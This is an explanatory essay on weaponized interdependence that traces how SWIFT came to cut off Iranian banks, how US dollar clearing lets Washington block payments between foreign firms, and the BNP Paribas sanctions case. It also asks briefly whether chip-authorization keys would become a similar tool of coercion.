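# Weaponized interdependence: how payment networks and chip supply chains became tools of coercion, and whether chip-authorization keys would follow

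## What does it mean to weaponize interdependence?

A state weaponizes interdependence when it uses its authority over the central points of a shared economic network to coerce others. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague who had authorised an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. His bank cancelled his Visa card because Visa is an American system, according to the news report *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. He can also no longer use most credit cards in Europe, where Visa and Mastercard dominate the market, according to *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026).

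The standard account of this power comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that banks and firms seeking efficiency built networks in which most traffic passes through a few central points, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. A government with authority over such a point can read the traffic or deny someone use of the point, whether or not the network's builders intended this. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more loosely as a condition in which an "actor" (not necessarily a state) can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The idea has since spread well beyond academic journals. In February 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein, in a conversation with Farrell, identified it as underlying the Canadian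 prime minister Mark Carney's analysis of world politics.

### Why networks form hubs

Network theory describes a network as nodes (here banks, firms or computers) and the links between them. A hub is a node that carries a large share of the traffic. Suppose 100 banks want to send each other payment instructions. Linking every pair with a private line takes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 lines, while linking each bank to a central exchange takes 100. A 101st bank would have to pay for 100 new lines to join without the exchange, but only one with it.

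Besides cheaper wiring, Farrell and Newman point to network effects. A messaging service becomes more valuable to each bank as more banks use it, so newcomers tend to choose the service with the most members. Models of "preferential attachment" give the same result. In the simplest model, the chance that a newcomer links to an existing node is proportional to the number of links that node already has. A bank with 40 links is therefore ten times as likely to get the next one as a bank with four, and small early leads grow into large ones. Institutions at central nodes also see more deals and learn more from them, which gives others another reason to connect. A better product may not be enough to displace an existing hub, because the first few users to switch would have hardly anyone to exchange messages with. A challenger has to get many users to move at about the same time.

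SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries most payment messages between banks in different countries, grew in roughly this way. Until the 1970s banks sent instructions abroad by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York (later Citibank) built its own system, MARTI, and hoped to sell it to the rest of the industry. Its competitors in Europe and the United States worried about depending on a rival, so a group of them founded SWIFT in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the contest between New York and London. It carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. (Private lines between 11,000 institutions would number about 60 million.)

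The banks that wanted to avoid dependence on one hub ended up building another, SWIFT, and competition law then made it stronger. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French postal operator, and in 1997 the European Commission held that SWIFT had a monopoly position and had to open its network. According to Farrell and Newman, more institutions then joined and came to rely on it.

The location of hubs is partly an accident of timing. American and other Western firms led the relevant technologies when the latest wave of globalization came, and the rich-get-richer process then widened their lead.

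### Watching and cutting off

Whoever controls a hub has two kinds of power. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one or a few people could observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others use of the hub.

The example of the 100 banks shows why the shape of the network matters so much. If every pair of banks shares the same amount of traffic and there is no exchange, a government that commands one bank sees the traffic on that bank's 99 lines, which is 2% of the total. To isolate another bank, it needs the cooperation of every bank that deals with the target. With an exchange, the government only has to order the operator to reveal all the traffic or delete the target from the membership list.

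Governments understood both effects long before computers. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James on Britain before the First World War, whose planners could see where strategic goods were going because the world's trade, finance and insurance ran through London. Britain also had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and it drew up extensive plans to use that position to disrupt enemy economies. Germany tried to develop wireless technology to bypass British submarine cables. The main difference today is that banks and internet companies keep searchable archives of what their customers do, so a state may learn far more by demanding those files than its own spies could collect.

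### The two conditions

Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. These institutions include a capable regulator and statutes that let officials give orders and punish disobedience. The state's own laws must also allow the intended use. European privacy law, for example, limits how much data internet providers may collect or store, which makes the panopticon effect harder for European governments to exploit. Such limits can last because people at home may fear that a new power over foreigners will one day apply to them.

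Finance shows the difference that institutions make. The US Treasury has strong legal powers that date from after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and an Office of Foreign Assets Control that administers sanctions. The European Union has SWIFT on its territory but no comparable office, and as of 2019 it had managed to control SWIFT only when its members, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on sanctions. In data privacy the positions are reversed. The EU built up central regulation while the United States did not, and European rules have effects worldwide. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), Newman wrote that leverage over global networks depends a lot on "regulatory capacity", the ability to monitor, define and enforce a set of political objectives, which is why China and Japan lack American leverage in many areas even though they have big markets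 too.

There is less evidence for this second condition than for hubs. The main contrasting case is the internet, where the United States watched a great deal of traffic but did not cut countries off. Farrell and Newman attribute this both to missing institutions and to a belief in Washington that an open network served American interests. Because both causes were at work, we can't tell from this case how much the institutions mattered by themselves.

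According to the theory, when no single state controls a hub, the states that share authority over it need to act together to use it. SWIFT is subject to European law but also exposed to American pressure, and Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could easily have forced it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 without the other. The need for joint action looks more like a tendency than a rule, since SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again in 2018 under an American threat that the EU opposed.

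### How it differs from older kinds of economic power

A state with a large market can threaten to close it. In The Wilson Quarterly, Newman gives the example of the EU telling Boeing that its aircraft may not land in Europe unless they meet European environmental standards. Farrell thinks much of what China does is similar, such as requiring foreign firms to form joint ventures before they can enter its market.

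One country's dependence on another is a separate case. The pressure comes from a good that the buyer cannot easily get elsewhere, and it lasts only until the buyer can. Farrell told the Japan Economic Foundation that in many areas Japan could replace certain resources from China, though it would find doing so highly inconvenient.

Authority over a hub reaches further than either, because it affects dealings between other parties. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU could have closed only their own markets, their adversaries could easily have turned to other financial partners. That option is lost when those partners also use the hub. Guillou experienced both situations. Corlin recounts that Guillou booked a hotel in France through the American travel company Expedia, which cancelled the reservation hours later. He could have called the hotel instead. He had no similar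 way around the loss of his cards, because the shops and banks around him use the same two networks.

The distinction matters because people now apply the term to almost any economic pressure. Farrell and Newman object to this broad use in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion* (2021). They restate that traditional sanctions denied a target access to a domestic market, while the newer ones deny access to the networks that underlie the world economy. The theory also explains less where trade has no hub. They give the example of oil, which has enough buyers and sellers that nobody controls a central point in the market.

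### The liberal view

The theory argues against a school that sees interdependence as a restraint on power. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accepted that, as a "first approximation", the United States looked like the hub of global networks, but they thought this picture was incomplete because other hubs exist. They also expected lopsided networks to even out over time as parties who could reach each other only through an intermediary built direct connections. Nye later added that entangled states have a reason not to attack each other's systems, since doing so may damage their own.

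Anne-Marie Slaughter, another scholar in this tradition, prefers the image of a web to that of a chessboard. Many paths join any two points in a web, so a state achieves its aims by finding suitable partners. Slaughter calls this "power with", as opposed to "power over".

The two sides make different predictions about what happens to hubs over time, and on SWIFT, at least, the record favours Farrell and Newman, since the network became more central over four decades. They also cite studies of trade and banking that find the United States and Britain exceptionally well connected. But they call their case studies a "plausibility probe", and they picked finance and the internet partly because of their importance to security. Two such cases show that networks can concentrate power, but provide little evidence of how many do. The liberal point about mutual dependence also survives in part, because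 Farrell and Newman themselves call network structures "enduring, but not immutable" and expect targets, and eventually allies, to look for ways around a hub that governments use too often. Scholars speak of an economic security dilemma when one state's protective measures alarm another.

### Payments, sanctions and export controls

Suppose a company in Lisbon owes $100,000 to a supplier in Nairobi. Its bank sends a payment message, an electronic instruction that identifies the payer, the payee, the amount and the banks involved. SWIFT carries these messages but never holds the money. In clearing, banks work out what they owe each other. If one bank owes another $10 million at the end of the day and is owed $7 million in return, they can net the two debts and leave $3 million to pay. Settlement is the final payment of that balance. An institution where both banks have accounts moves the $3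 million from one account to the other.

Banks settle most dollar payments through accounts and systems in the United States, a process called dollar clearing. A foreign bank without direct access usually relies on a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank that has access. A government can interfere with either the payment messages or the transfer of money, but authority over the hub for one does not give it authority over the hub for the other.

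Sanctions are legal bans on dealings with a named person, organisation or country. The United States often starts by adding the target to a list. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that on October 9, 2026, the Treasury extended its measures from Guillou and other officials to the International Criminal Court itself by adding it to the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. A listing blocks the target's assets within American reach and restricts its transactions with "US persons", which include American companies as well as individuals. Quell's *'Piece by piece'* (2026) reports that the measures also cut the court off from using dollars.

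When the Treasury listed the court, it also issued four general licences, each permitting a class of transactions that the listing would otherwise forbid. One allows, for 180 days, the activities that the court needs to keep operating. The other three cover information technology, staff pensions and detainees. The State Department said that the 180 days would give the court's member countries time to show progress on American concerns, so the licence is a bargaining tool as well as a relief measure.

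In practice, the effects of sanctions go beyond what the law requires. Some banks automatically reject any payment that involves a sanctioned person, and Corlin quotes Guillou on colleagues whose transfers failed because the receiving bank declined them. Officials don't have to order this "over-compliance", because a bank risks a penalty if it allows a prohibited payment but loses only a little business if it refuses a legal one.

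Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no link to the sanctioning state. Many of the penalties that the United States restored against Iran in 2018 worked this way and applied even to foreign firms with no American presence. Newman described secondary sanctions to The Wilson Quarterly as domestic law with global consequences. Foreign companies have to take them seriously mainly because they or their banks need the American financial system.

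Under export controls, a government lists the goods, software and technology it considers sensitive, and exporters need a licence to send them to certain places or users. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to send listed goods to. Its foreign direct product rule applies these controls to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment.

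Export controls and SWIFT have different origins, which affects how each can change. SWIFT's founders wanted common standards and cheaper transactions among member banks. They didn't design it to coerce foreign states, so governments that wanted to use it that way had to impose a new purpose on an operator with good commercial reasons to stay neutral. Export controls were meant to deny people goods from the beginning. The law already gave officials the power and the job of refusing exports, and governments extended that power from goods leaving the country to goods that had never been there. Farrell and Newman's account of businesses accidentally giving states a means of coercion therefore fits SWIFT closely but fits chips only in part, because commercial logic concentrated the supply chain but lawmakers deliberately created the power to restrict it. A chip-authorization key is a secret key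 whose holder signs the permission that a specially built chip needs to keep running. Such a key would put a similarly deliberate means of coercion inside the chip itself.

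## How did SWIFT become a sanctions tool, and how was Iran cut off?

SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 because EU law required it. It suspended some of them again in November 2018, although EU law did not require it to do so. Its managers had long argued that a company that carries messages should not have to police them. They lost that argument first over surveillance, after September 2001, and then over excluding banks, about a decade later.

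### From telex to monopoly

In the 1960s banks usually arranged payments abroad by telex, a laborious process that Scott and Zachariadis describe in *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*. For each message a clerk used printed tables to calculate a "test key" from details such as the currency and the amount, and the receiving bank repeated the calculation to check that nobody had altered the text. Messages had no fixed format, so staff had to read and retype them, and a single cross-border transaction often took more than ten messages.

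Sixty-eight banks from the United States and ten European countries joined a study of a shared network around 1970. The Dutch banker Jan Kraa, one of its main promoters, wanted the banks to own the network together. The study's consultants first favored Amsterdam for the headquarters, but Brussels was chosen for regulatory, legal and tax reasons. The consultants also preferred a cooperative under Belgian law to an international association, which would have faced tight limits on profits. The 239 founding banks, from 15 countries, established SWIFT as a Belgian cooperative on May 3, 1973. Rivalry between New York and London and the details of Belgian company law therefore determined whose sanctions would bind the network forty years later.

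First National City Bank took part in the study but kept developing MARTI. It then told its correspondent banks to adopt MARTI by March 31, 1975. The banker Renato Polo recalled being told that the bank would send back any instruction in another form. Scott and Zachariadis credit this ultimatum with a rush of banks to SWIFT, although by their count membership rose only from 239 at the founding to 270 at the end of 1975. The ultimatum may have mattered more in persuading existing members to commit. Prince Albert of Belgium sent the first SWIFT message on May 9, 1977, and MARTI closed the same year.

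Alec Nacamuli, who worked on the original study, had predicted that traffic would peak at 300,000 messages a day. The table combines Scott and Zachariadis's figures up to 2012 with 2024 figures from *CEO's annual letter to shareholders* by SWIFT's chief executive, Pérez-Tasso (2025).

| Year | Institutions | Countries and territories | Messages in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 518 | 22 | 3.4 million |
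| 1987 | 2,360 | 64 | 222 million |
| 1997 | 6,176 | 164 | 812 million |
| 2007 | 8,332 | 208 | 3.5 billion |
| 2012 | 10,279 | 212 | 4.6 billion |
| 2024 | more than 11,500 | 224 | more than 13.4 billion |

The 2024 total averages 53.3 million messages a day. Traffic grew by a double-digit percentage again in 2025, with a record of over 68 million messages in one day, according to Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025). The network has kept growing despite Iran's disconnection in 2012 and the much larger Russian one that began in 2022.

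For its first two decades, SWIFT's members decided who could join. They admitted stockbrokers and exchanges in 1987 but kept out fund managers, who might take business from them, until 1992. That freedom ended in 1997, when the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly. SWIFT promised to change its membership rules, and the Commission suspended its case. EU law was thus first used to widen access to SWIFT, and it did not require the company to remove anyone until fifteen years later.

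### Who runs SWIFT, and whose law binds it

SWIFT belongs to about 2,400 financial institutions, which elect a board of 25 directors. Other institutions can use the network without owning a share. The National Bank of Belgium leads oversight of the company, alongside the other central banks of the G10 (which has eleven member countries) and the European Central Bank. Since 2012, central banks from other large economies have followed this oversight through a wider forum. SWIFT lists the People's Bank of China and the Bank of Russia among the forum's members.

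These overseers mainly try to keep the system running. In Financial Forum, the head of SWIFT oversight at the National Bank of Belgium describes five "high-level expectations" that cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. For most of SWIFT's history, the overseers could only press the company to meet them. A Belgian law of May 2025 adds enforceable requirements, including rules on the independence of directors. It was due to take effect in early 2026, according to Vincent Versluys of the National Bank in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (2025). The law gives the National Bank more power over how SWIFT manages itself, but the governments that make sanctions law still decide which countries' banks may use the network.

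EU regulations apply directly to companies in every member state, including SWIFT, which is a Belgian company. When a regulation forbids messaging services to a particular bank, SWIFT has to stop providing them.

The United States has no equivalent claim over the company as a whole, but can put pressure on it in several ways. American banks are among SWIFT's owners and users, and its chairman in 2012, Yawar Shah, represented the United States on the board. SWIFT also kept a complete copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, which was what the Treasury needed first.

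### Surveillance came first

Soon after becoming SWIFT's chief executive in 1992, Leonard Schrank met Alexander Karrer of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Officials there worried about drug money and thought SWIFT's messages could help them trace it. Schrank later said this was when the company began "to think the unthinkable", that it might hold data the authorities would want.

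SWIFT refused to hand anything over, arguing that it carried messages without processing the information in them, much like a telephone company, and that investigators should go to the banks. In 1993 it made this its formal policy, which Schrank summed up as "We don't do subpoena". It did agree to add a field to its payment messages that identified the person sending the money, and its system would reject any message that left the field blank. This made SWIFT's records more useful to anyone who later gained access to them.

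After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and asked SWIFT for data. SWIFT refused again, and this time the Treasury issued subpoenas. SWIFT could do little to resist because a full set of its records was in the United States. It complied, but its lawyers negotiated a memorandum that limited the Treasury to targeted requests for defined purposes and provided for audits.

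The arrangement stayed secret until June 23, 2006, when *The New York Times* and other newspapers revealed it. Many of SWIFT's European members were angry to learn that American officials could read messages the company had promised to keep confidential. In September 2006 the Belgian privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had not fully complied with Belgian and EU data law. It took a much more favourable view in December 2008, after SWIFT had explained its system in detail and begun to change it.

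The main change was that SWIFT split its traffic into two zones by January 2010, so messages between European banks no longer passed through the United States. A subpoena served in Virginia could not reach those messages, so the Treasury needed European cooperation to keep reading them. An EU–US agreement provided that cooperation from August 2010. Farrell and Newman argue that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as Washington shared the results.

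Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French judge, reviewed the programme's safeguards for the EU, which reported in 2009 that the programme had been valuable against terrorism, notably in Europe. But the evidence remains confidential, and Scott and Zachariadis doubt that anyone can verify the programme's effectiveness until that changes. The programme did weaken SWIFT's old defence that what its users did was not its concern, because officials had used the company's records against terrorist networks for years.

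### Seven weeks in 2012

The EU had imposed sanctions on Iranian banks well before 2012, but SWIFT still carried their messages and left the sending and receiving banks to check whether a payment was legal. Gottfried Leibbrandt, who became chief executive later in 2012, compared SWIFT to the internet, saying it connected everybody and did not listen in. A sanctioned Iranian bank could therefore keep using SWIFT, a Belgian company, to send payment instructions to any bank outside Europe that was still willing to deal with it.

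United Against Nuclear Iran, a New York advocacy group, set out to close this gap. Its founders included the American diplomats Mark Wallace, Richard Holbrooke and Dennis Ross and the former CIA director James Woolsey. On January 30, 2012, the group wrote to SWIFT, alleging that Iran used the network to finance a nuclear weapons programme and terrorism, and that SWIFT was breaking American and European sanctions law. The group drew on SWIFT's annual report, which reported 19 Iranian member banks and 25 other connected Iranian institutions.

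These institutions sent about 1.16 million messages in 2010, less than 0.03% of SWIFT's traffic. Dropping them would take almost no business from SWIFT but would cut their main link to foreign banks. SWIFT objected because it wanted to remain neutral. If it removed one country's banks for political reasons, other members might wonder whether theirs would be next.

On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that would have allowed the United States to impose sanctions on SWIFT. SWIFT replied the same day that it was neutral and complied with the law everywhere it operated. A few days later it announced it was working with American and European authorities to find "the right multilateral legal framework". By February 17 it was ready to carry out whatever those authorities agreed on.

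SWIFT could already expel Iranian banks without a binding order. As *The Wall Street Journal* pointed out during the campaign, its bylaws let it expel a user that harmed its reputation, and gave being under sanctions as an example. SWIFT preferred to wait for an order, probably because it then would not have to take responsibility for the choice or explain why it didn't expel others.

On March 15, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, adopted Decision 2012/152/CFSP, prohibiting specialised financial messaging services to Iranian banks under EU sanctions. The Belgian Treasury confirmed that SWIFT had to comply, according to a company statement reproduced in The Iran Primer (2012). Lázaro Campos, then SWIFT's chief executive, called disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". The ban took effect at 16:00 GMT on March 17, according to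 Mondaq's *EU decision leads to SWIFT disconnect of Iranian financial institutions*. An EU regulation followed on March 23.

DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported that "some 30" banks lost access, but Leibbrandt later put the number at 24. His figure is probably more reliable because it came from the company after the event. If he is right, and if the 2010 count of 44 Iranian institutions on SWIFT still held, about 20 kept their connection. The common description of Iran as "cut off from SWIFT" is therefore too broad. Some members of Congress had wanted a much more complete ban.

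Disconnection stopped the banks from exchanging messages that other banks would trust and could process automatically, but it did not take any of their money. A sanctioned Iranian bank that wanted a bank in Asia to pay a supplier could still telephone, send a telex or use an Iranian bank that remained on the network. But the Asian bank would have to check the instruction by hand, much as clerks had done in the 1960s, and might decide the business was not worth the trouble or the legal risk.

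### Could either side have done it alone?

Farrell and Newman's doubts about either side acting alone fit the events of early 2012. The EU had legal authority over SWIFT and its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, but it had left the messaging gap open since imposing its earlier sanctions. It closed the gap within seven weeks of the start of the American campaign.

The US government was willing to act but had no direct authority to tell a Belgian company whom to serve. Sanctions on SWIFT would also have hurt American banks, which used the same network for payments abroad. If the EU had ordered SWIFT to keep the Iranian banks, the company would have faced conflicting US and EU laws, as it had over the subpoenas.

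Congress kept the threat of sanctions in place after SWIFT complied. A law that President Obama signed on August 10, 2012, allowed but did not require the president to sanction messaging services that dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. In effect, the law deferred to the EU as long as the European list of banks stayed "substantially similar" to the American one. Europe therefore cooperated partly by consent and partly because staying close to American policy avoided a confrontation.

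### Reconnection and a second cut-off

Iran reached a nuclear agreement with six world powers and the EU in July 2015, accepting limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. According to Farrell and Newman, Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, had made lifting the SWIFT ban a top priority in the talks, though the remark they quote, that the deal would be "made or broken", refers to American sanctions in general. In January 2016 the EU removed many of the affected banks from its sanctions list and SWIFT reconnected them, but American rules still kept nearly all Iranian business out of dollar clearing.

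In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, and his administration restored American sanctions in stages up to November. The EU still supported the deal and opposed a new SWIFT ban. The European and American sanctions lists no longer matched, so SWIFT lost the protection that matching lists had given it since 2012. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks that November after American officials threatened it with sanctions.

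SWIFT says it made the 2018 suspension, which it calls "regrettable" and an "isolated event", to protect the stability of the wider financial system after "an assessment of the economic situation". It has never presented the decision as obedience to Washington. It also says that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and must follow EU law. The suspension is difficult to reconcile with either claim, since no EU measure required it. By then, EU law also forbade EU companies to comply with the restored American sanctions, which may explain why SWIFT gave financial stability as its reason.

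Europe's objection did not stop SWIFT from cutting off the Iranian banks, evidently because SWIFT feared American sanctions more than European displeasure. But the objection did make the cutoff politically damaging. In August 2018, Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for European payment channels independent of the United States, and European governments later set up a small one, INSTEX, for trade with Iran.

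US and European policy aligned again in 2025, when Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of violating the nuclear agreement and used the agreement's "snapback" procedure to restore UN sanctions at the end of September. On September 29 the EU reinstated its own measures, including a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank and major commercial banks. A 2012 EU rule bars SWIFT from serving banks on the EU's sanctions list, so relisting a bank also reinstates that ban. SWIFT's account of its disconnections, which runs to July 2025, records no reconnection of the banks it suspended in 2018. For those banks, the EU's decision probably changed the legal basis of an exclusion that had already lasted almost seven years.

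### What the cut-off cost Iran

The US Energy Information Administration estimated that Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012, and its oil revenue from $95 billion to $69 billion. The SWIFT ban was only one of several measures that came within a few months of each other, although commentators often cite figures like these as its effect.

An American law signed on December 31, 2011, threatened to close the US accounts of foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. The EU agreed on an oil embargo on January 23, a week before the advocacy group's letter to SWIFT, and the embargo took full effect on July 1. European insurers also had to stop covering tankers that carried Iranian crude. The embargo would have cut off a group of major customers even if every Iranian bank had stayed on SWIFT.

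Comparing the periods before and after March 2012 therefore cannot isolate SWIFT's effect. Iran's later changes in access to SWIFT also coincided with changes in other sanctions. In January 2016 the EU lifted its oil embargo and let the banks reconnect at the same time, so any recovery in exports could have come from either. In 2018 buyers had been cutting their orders for months before the November suspension because they knew American oil sanctions were coming.

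The 2012 ban may have had a smaller effect of its own than the headlines suggested, because it applied only to banks already under EU sanctions. Those banks had lost most of their legal business with Europe, so the ban mainly made it harder for them to deal with banks in other regions. Banks in those regions could still reach the Iranian institutions that remained connected. Scott and Zachariadis also noted that Iranian businesses were finding other ways to move funds, and that sanctioned banks could challenge their listing.

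On the other side, an EU official predicted at the time that the measure could "seriously cripple" Iranian banking. Joanna Caytas, a writer on sanctions law whom Farrell and Newman quote, compared disconnection to "crossing the nuclear threshold". These are judgements about how much banks need SWIFT, not measurements of what happened in Iran. The better evidence is that Iran's negotiators made reconnecting the banks a priority, which they would hardly have done if the alternatives had worked well. We still can't tell from this how many of the lost billions were due to the disconnection.

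## How can the United States block a dollar payment between two foreign companies?

Most dollar payments between foreign companies pass through banks in New York, which have to obey American sanctions whoever the payer and payee are. If one of these banks finds that a payment involves a sanctioned party, it has to freeze the money. The United States can also punish foreign banks for payments that don't pass through New York, by closing the accounts they need for the rest of their dollar business.

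### From a refiner to a trader

Suppose a refiner in Turkey owes a trader in Dubai $20 million for a cargo of crude oil, and neither company has any presence in the United States. The refiner's Turkish bank keeps its dollars in a correspondent account at a New York bank, Bank A. The trader's bank in Dubai keeps its dollars at another New York bank, Bank B.

The Turkish bank deducts $20 million from the refiner's balance and sends instructions over SWIFT. It can either send one message that passes from bank to bank or use a cover payment, in which it tells the Dubai bank directly that the money is coming and separately instructs Bank A to move it. Bank A then deducts $20 million from the Turkish bank's account and pays Bank B. Bank B credits the Dubai bank, which credits the trader. The dollars change owner but stay in the United States throughout.

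Bank A can pay Bank B through either of two systems. Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve Banks run, moves the full $20 million from Bank A's account at the Federal Reserve to Bank B's. CHIPS, which a group of banks owns, nets payments first, so if Bank B has $18 million of payments to Bank A waiting, CHIPS can settle everything with $2 million. On average, $1 of funding settles about $26 of payments, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS®*, a description by the system's operator. (If both foreign banks used the same New York bank, it could simply debit one account and credit the other.)

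Fedwire settles more than $4.7 trillion a day, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services, though much of that is domestic. CHIPS averaged $2.01 trillion a day in 2025 and $2.21 trillion in the first months of 2026, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics*. The number of CHIPS participants fell from 52 in 2011 to 42 in 2025, while the daily value rose by a quarter.

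The international part of the business is also concentrated. The Cleveland Fed's *Cross-Border Payments for Heartland Banks* (2026) counted about 4,500 domestically focused banks and 100 global ones on Fedwire in May 2025. The domestic banks typically reach other countries only through the global ones. American officials can therefore control the dollar payments of millions of foreign companies without supervising those companies, as long as about 100 banks that they already regulate obey them.

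### Freezing and refusing

Bank A and Bank B are "US persons", and so are the New York branches of foreign banks. The refiner, the trader and their own banks are not, so American law applies to the banks in the middle of the payment. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, part of the US bank regulators' joint examination manual, covers almost exactly this case. If a transfer between two offshore banks passes through a US bank and involves a party on the sanctions list, the US bank must block it.

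Banks find these payments with software that searches each message for listed names, embargoed countries and other telltale words or numbers. If Bank A's software finds that the trader is on the list, Bank A has to put the $20 million in a separate interest-bearing account. The Turkish bank can't cancel the order to get the money back. Only the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can authorise withdrawals, according to OFAC's *How does a financial institution block an account or a funds transfer?* (2002). The refiner no longer has the $20 million and, depending on its contract, may still owe the trader.

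In other cases nobody in the payment is on the list, but the underlying trade is illegal. Bank A then has to reject the payment, and the money stays with the Turkish bank. The manual's example is a payment between two unlisted companies for an export to Sudan, which was under a general US embargo until October 2017.

The bank must report a blocked or rejected payment to OFAC within 10 business days. For a rejected payment, it must also attach a copy of any related payment instructions, according to the rule as reproduced on the regulations site CustomsMobile. The Treasury learns from these reports who tried to pay whom, even when no money moves, so the same procedure both stops payments (the chokepoint effect) and gathers information about them (the panopticon effect).

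This screening depends on what the message contains. Under the older format for cover payments, Bank A might see only the names of two banks, not those of the refiner and trader. SWIFT closed this gap in November 2009 with a new message that has mandatory fields for both companies, according to FFIEC's *Funds Transfers*. Foreign companies and banks that hide a name can also break American law, because causing someone else to violate it is a crime.

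### From single payments to whole banks

The main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, of December 28, 1977. It lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then prohibit certain payments. He must renew the emergency every year. The text, in Justia's *Presidential authorities* (2000), covers payments "between, by, through, or to any banking institution" in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The word "through" covers the refiner's payment, which neither starts nor ends in New York.

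IEEPA lets officials stop a payment in New York. Section 311 of the USA Patriot Act, signed on October 26, 2001, also lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and forbid US banks to keep correspondent accounts for it.

In September 2005 the Treasury proposed doing this to Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macao that it accused of laundering money for North Korea. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings. Macao's authorities took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. The proposal alone had done most of the damage by the time the American ban became final in March 2007.

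Next, in November 2008, OFAC revoked the "U-turn" exemption for Iran. US sanctions already barred most dealings with the country, but the exemption had let American banks act as intermediaries for Iran-related dollar payments between two banks that were neither American nor Iranian. It got its name because the money entered the United States and went straight out again. After the change, a European bank could no longer lawfully send an Iranian customer's dollars through New York, though it could still serve that customer in euros.

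Congress targeted that remaining business with the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, signed on July 1, 2010. Foreign banks that knowingly handled significant transactions in any currency for Iran's Revolutionary Guards or for blacklisted Iranian banks could lose their US correspondent accounts. If the Turkish bank in the example made a large euro payment for the Revolutionary Guards, no New York bank would see it, but the Turkish bank could lose its account at Bank A. Without that account, it could not pay for the refiner's oil, even though the oil purchase was legal.

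The Treasury used the act in July 2012 against China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. Kunlun kept handling Iranian payments, which suggests that the threat works less well on a bank with little other dollar business to lose.

On December 22, 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14114 applied the same threat to foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. The Treasury can restrict or close such a bank's correspondent accounts, or block all of its property under U.S. jurisdiction. These penalties can apply even if the bank did not know what it was handling, so a bank with Russian customers risks sanctions if it fails to notice who is behind a purchase.

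### BNP Paribas

The largest sanctions penalty on a bank was for breaking the older, simpler rule about payments through New York. In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to plead guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban parties. The Justice Department's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2014) lists the facts the bank admitted.

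Most of the money was Sudanese. The United States imposed an embargo on Sudan in November 1997, and BNP's Geneva subsidiary soon became the only European correspondent of a bank owned by the Sudanese government. By 2006 Sudan depended heavily on the subsidiary, which held about half of the country's foreign-currency assets and managed letters of credit (bank guarantees of payment) for about a quarter of its exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90% of these letters of credit were in dollars, so the subsidiary depended on New York to clear the payments.

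BNP got the payments past the American filters by leaving out names. Customers asked it to pay "without mentioning our name", and until 2004 its written policy told staff never to list Sudanese entities in messages to American banks. It also used what employees called "satellite banks", which were in neither Sudan nor the United States. A Sudanese bank would move dollars from its account at BNP Geneva to a satellite bank's account there. The satellite bank would then pay the real recipient through New York in its own name, often waiting a day or two so that nobody could match the two transfers.

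In 2004 American regulators found weaknesses in the controls at BNP's New York branch, and BNP's executives responded by sending the Sudanese payments through an unrelated American bank. A law firm had advised them that US sanctions applied to any dollar payment cleared in the United States, but that BNP might escape punishment if its American branch was not involved. New legal opinions in 2006 warned that this was wrong, and in July of that year BNP told all its branches that they had to take US sanctions into account for dollar payments. It then processed another $6.4 billion for Sudanese parties before stopping in June 2007, a month after OFAC officials raised the matter.

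The conduct involving Cuba and Iran was smaller but lasted longer. After American banks blocked some Cuban payments in 2006, BNP removed the Cuban names and sent the money again as a lump sum. In December 2006, BNP began handling dollar payments for an Iranian-controlled gas company registered in Dubai. The U-turn exemption made those payments legal at the time, but BNP was still handling them in November 2012, four years after the exemption ended and they became a crime.

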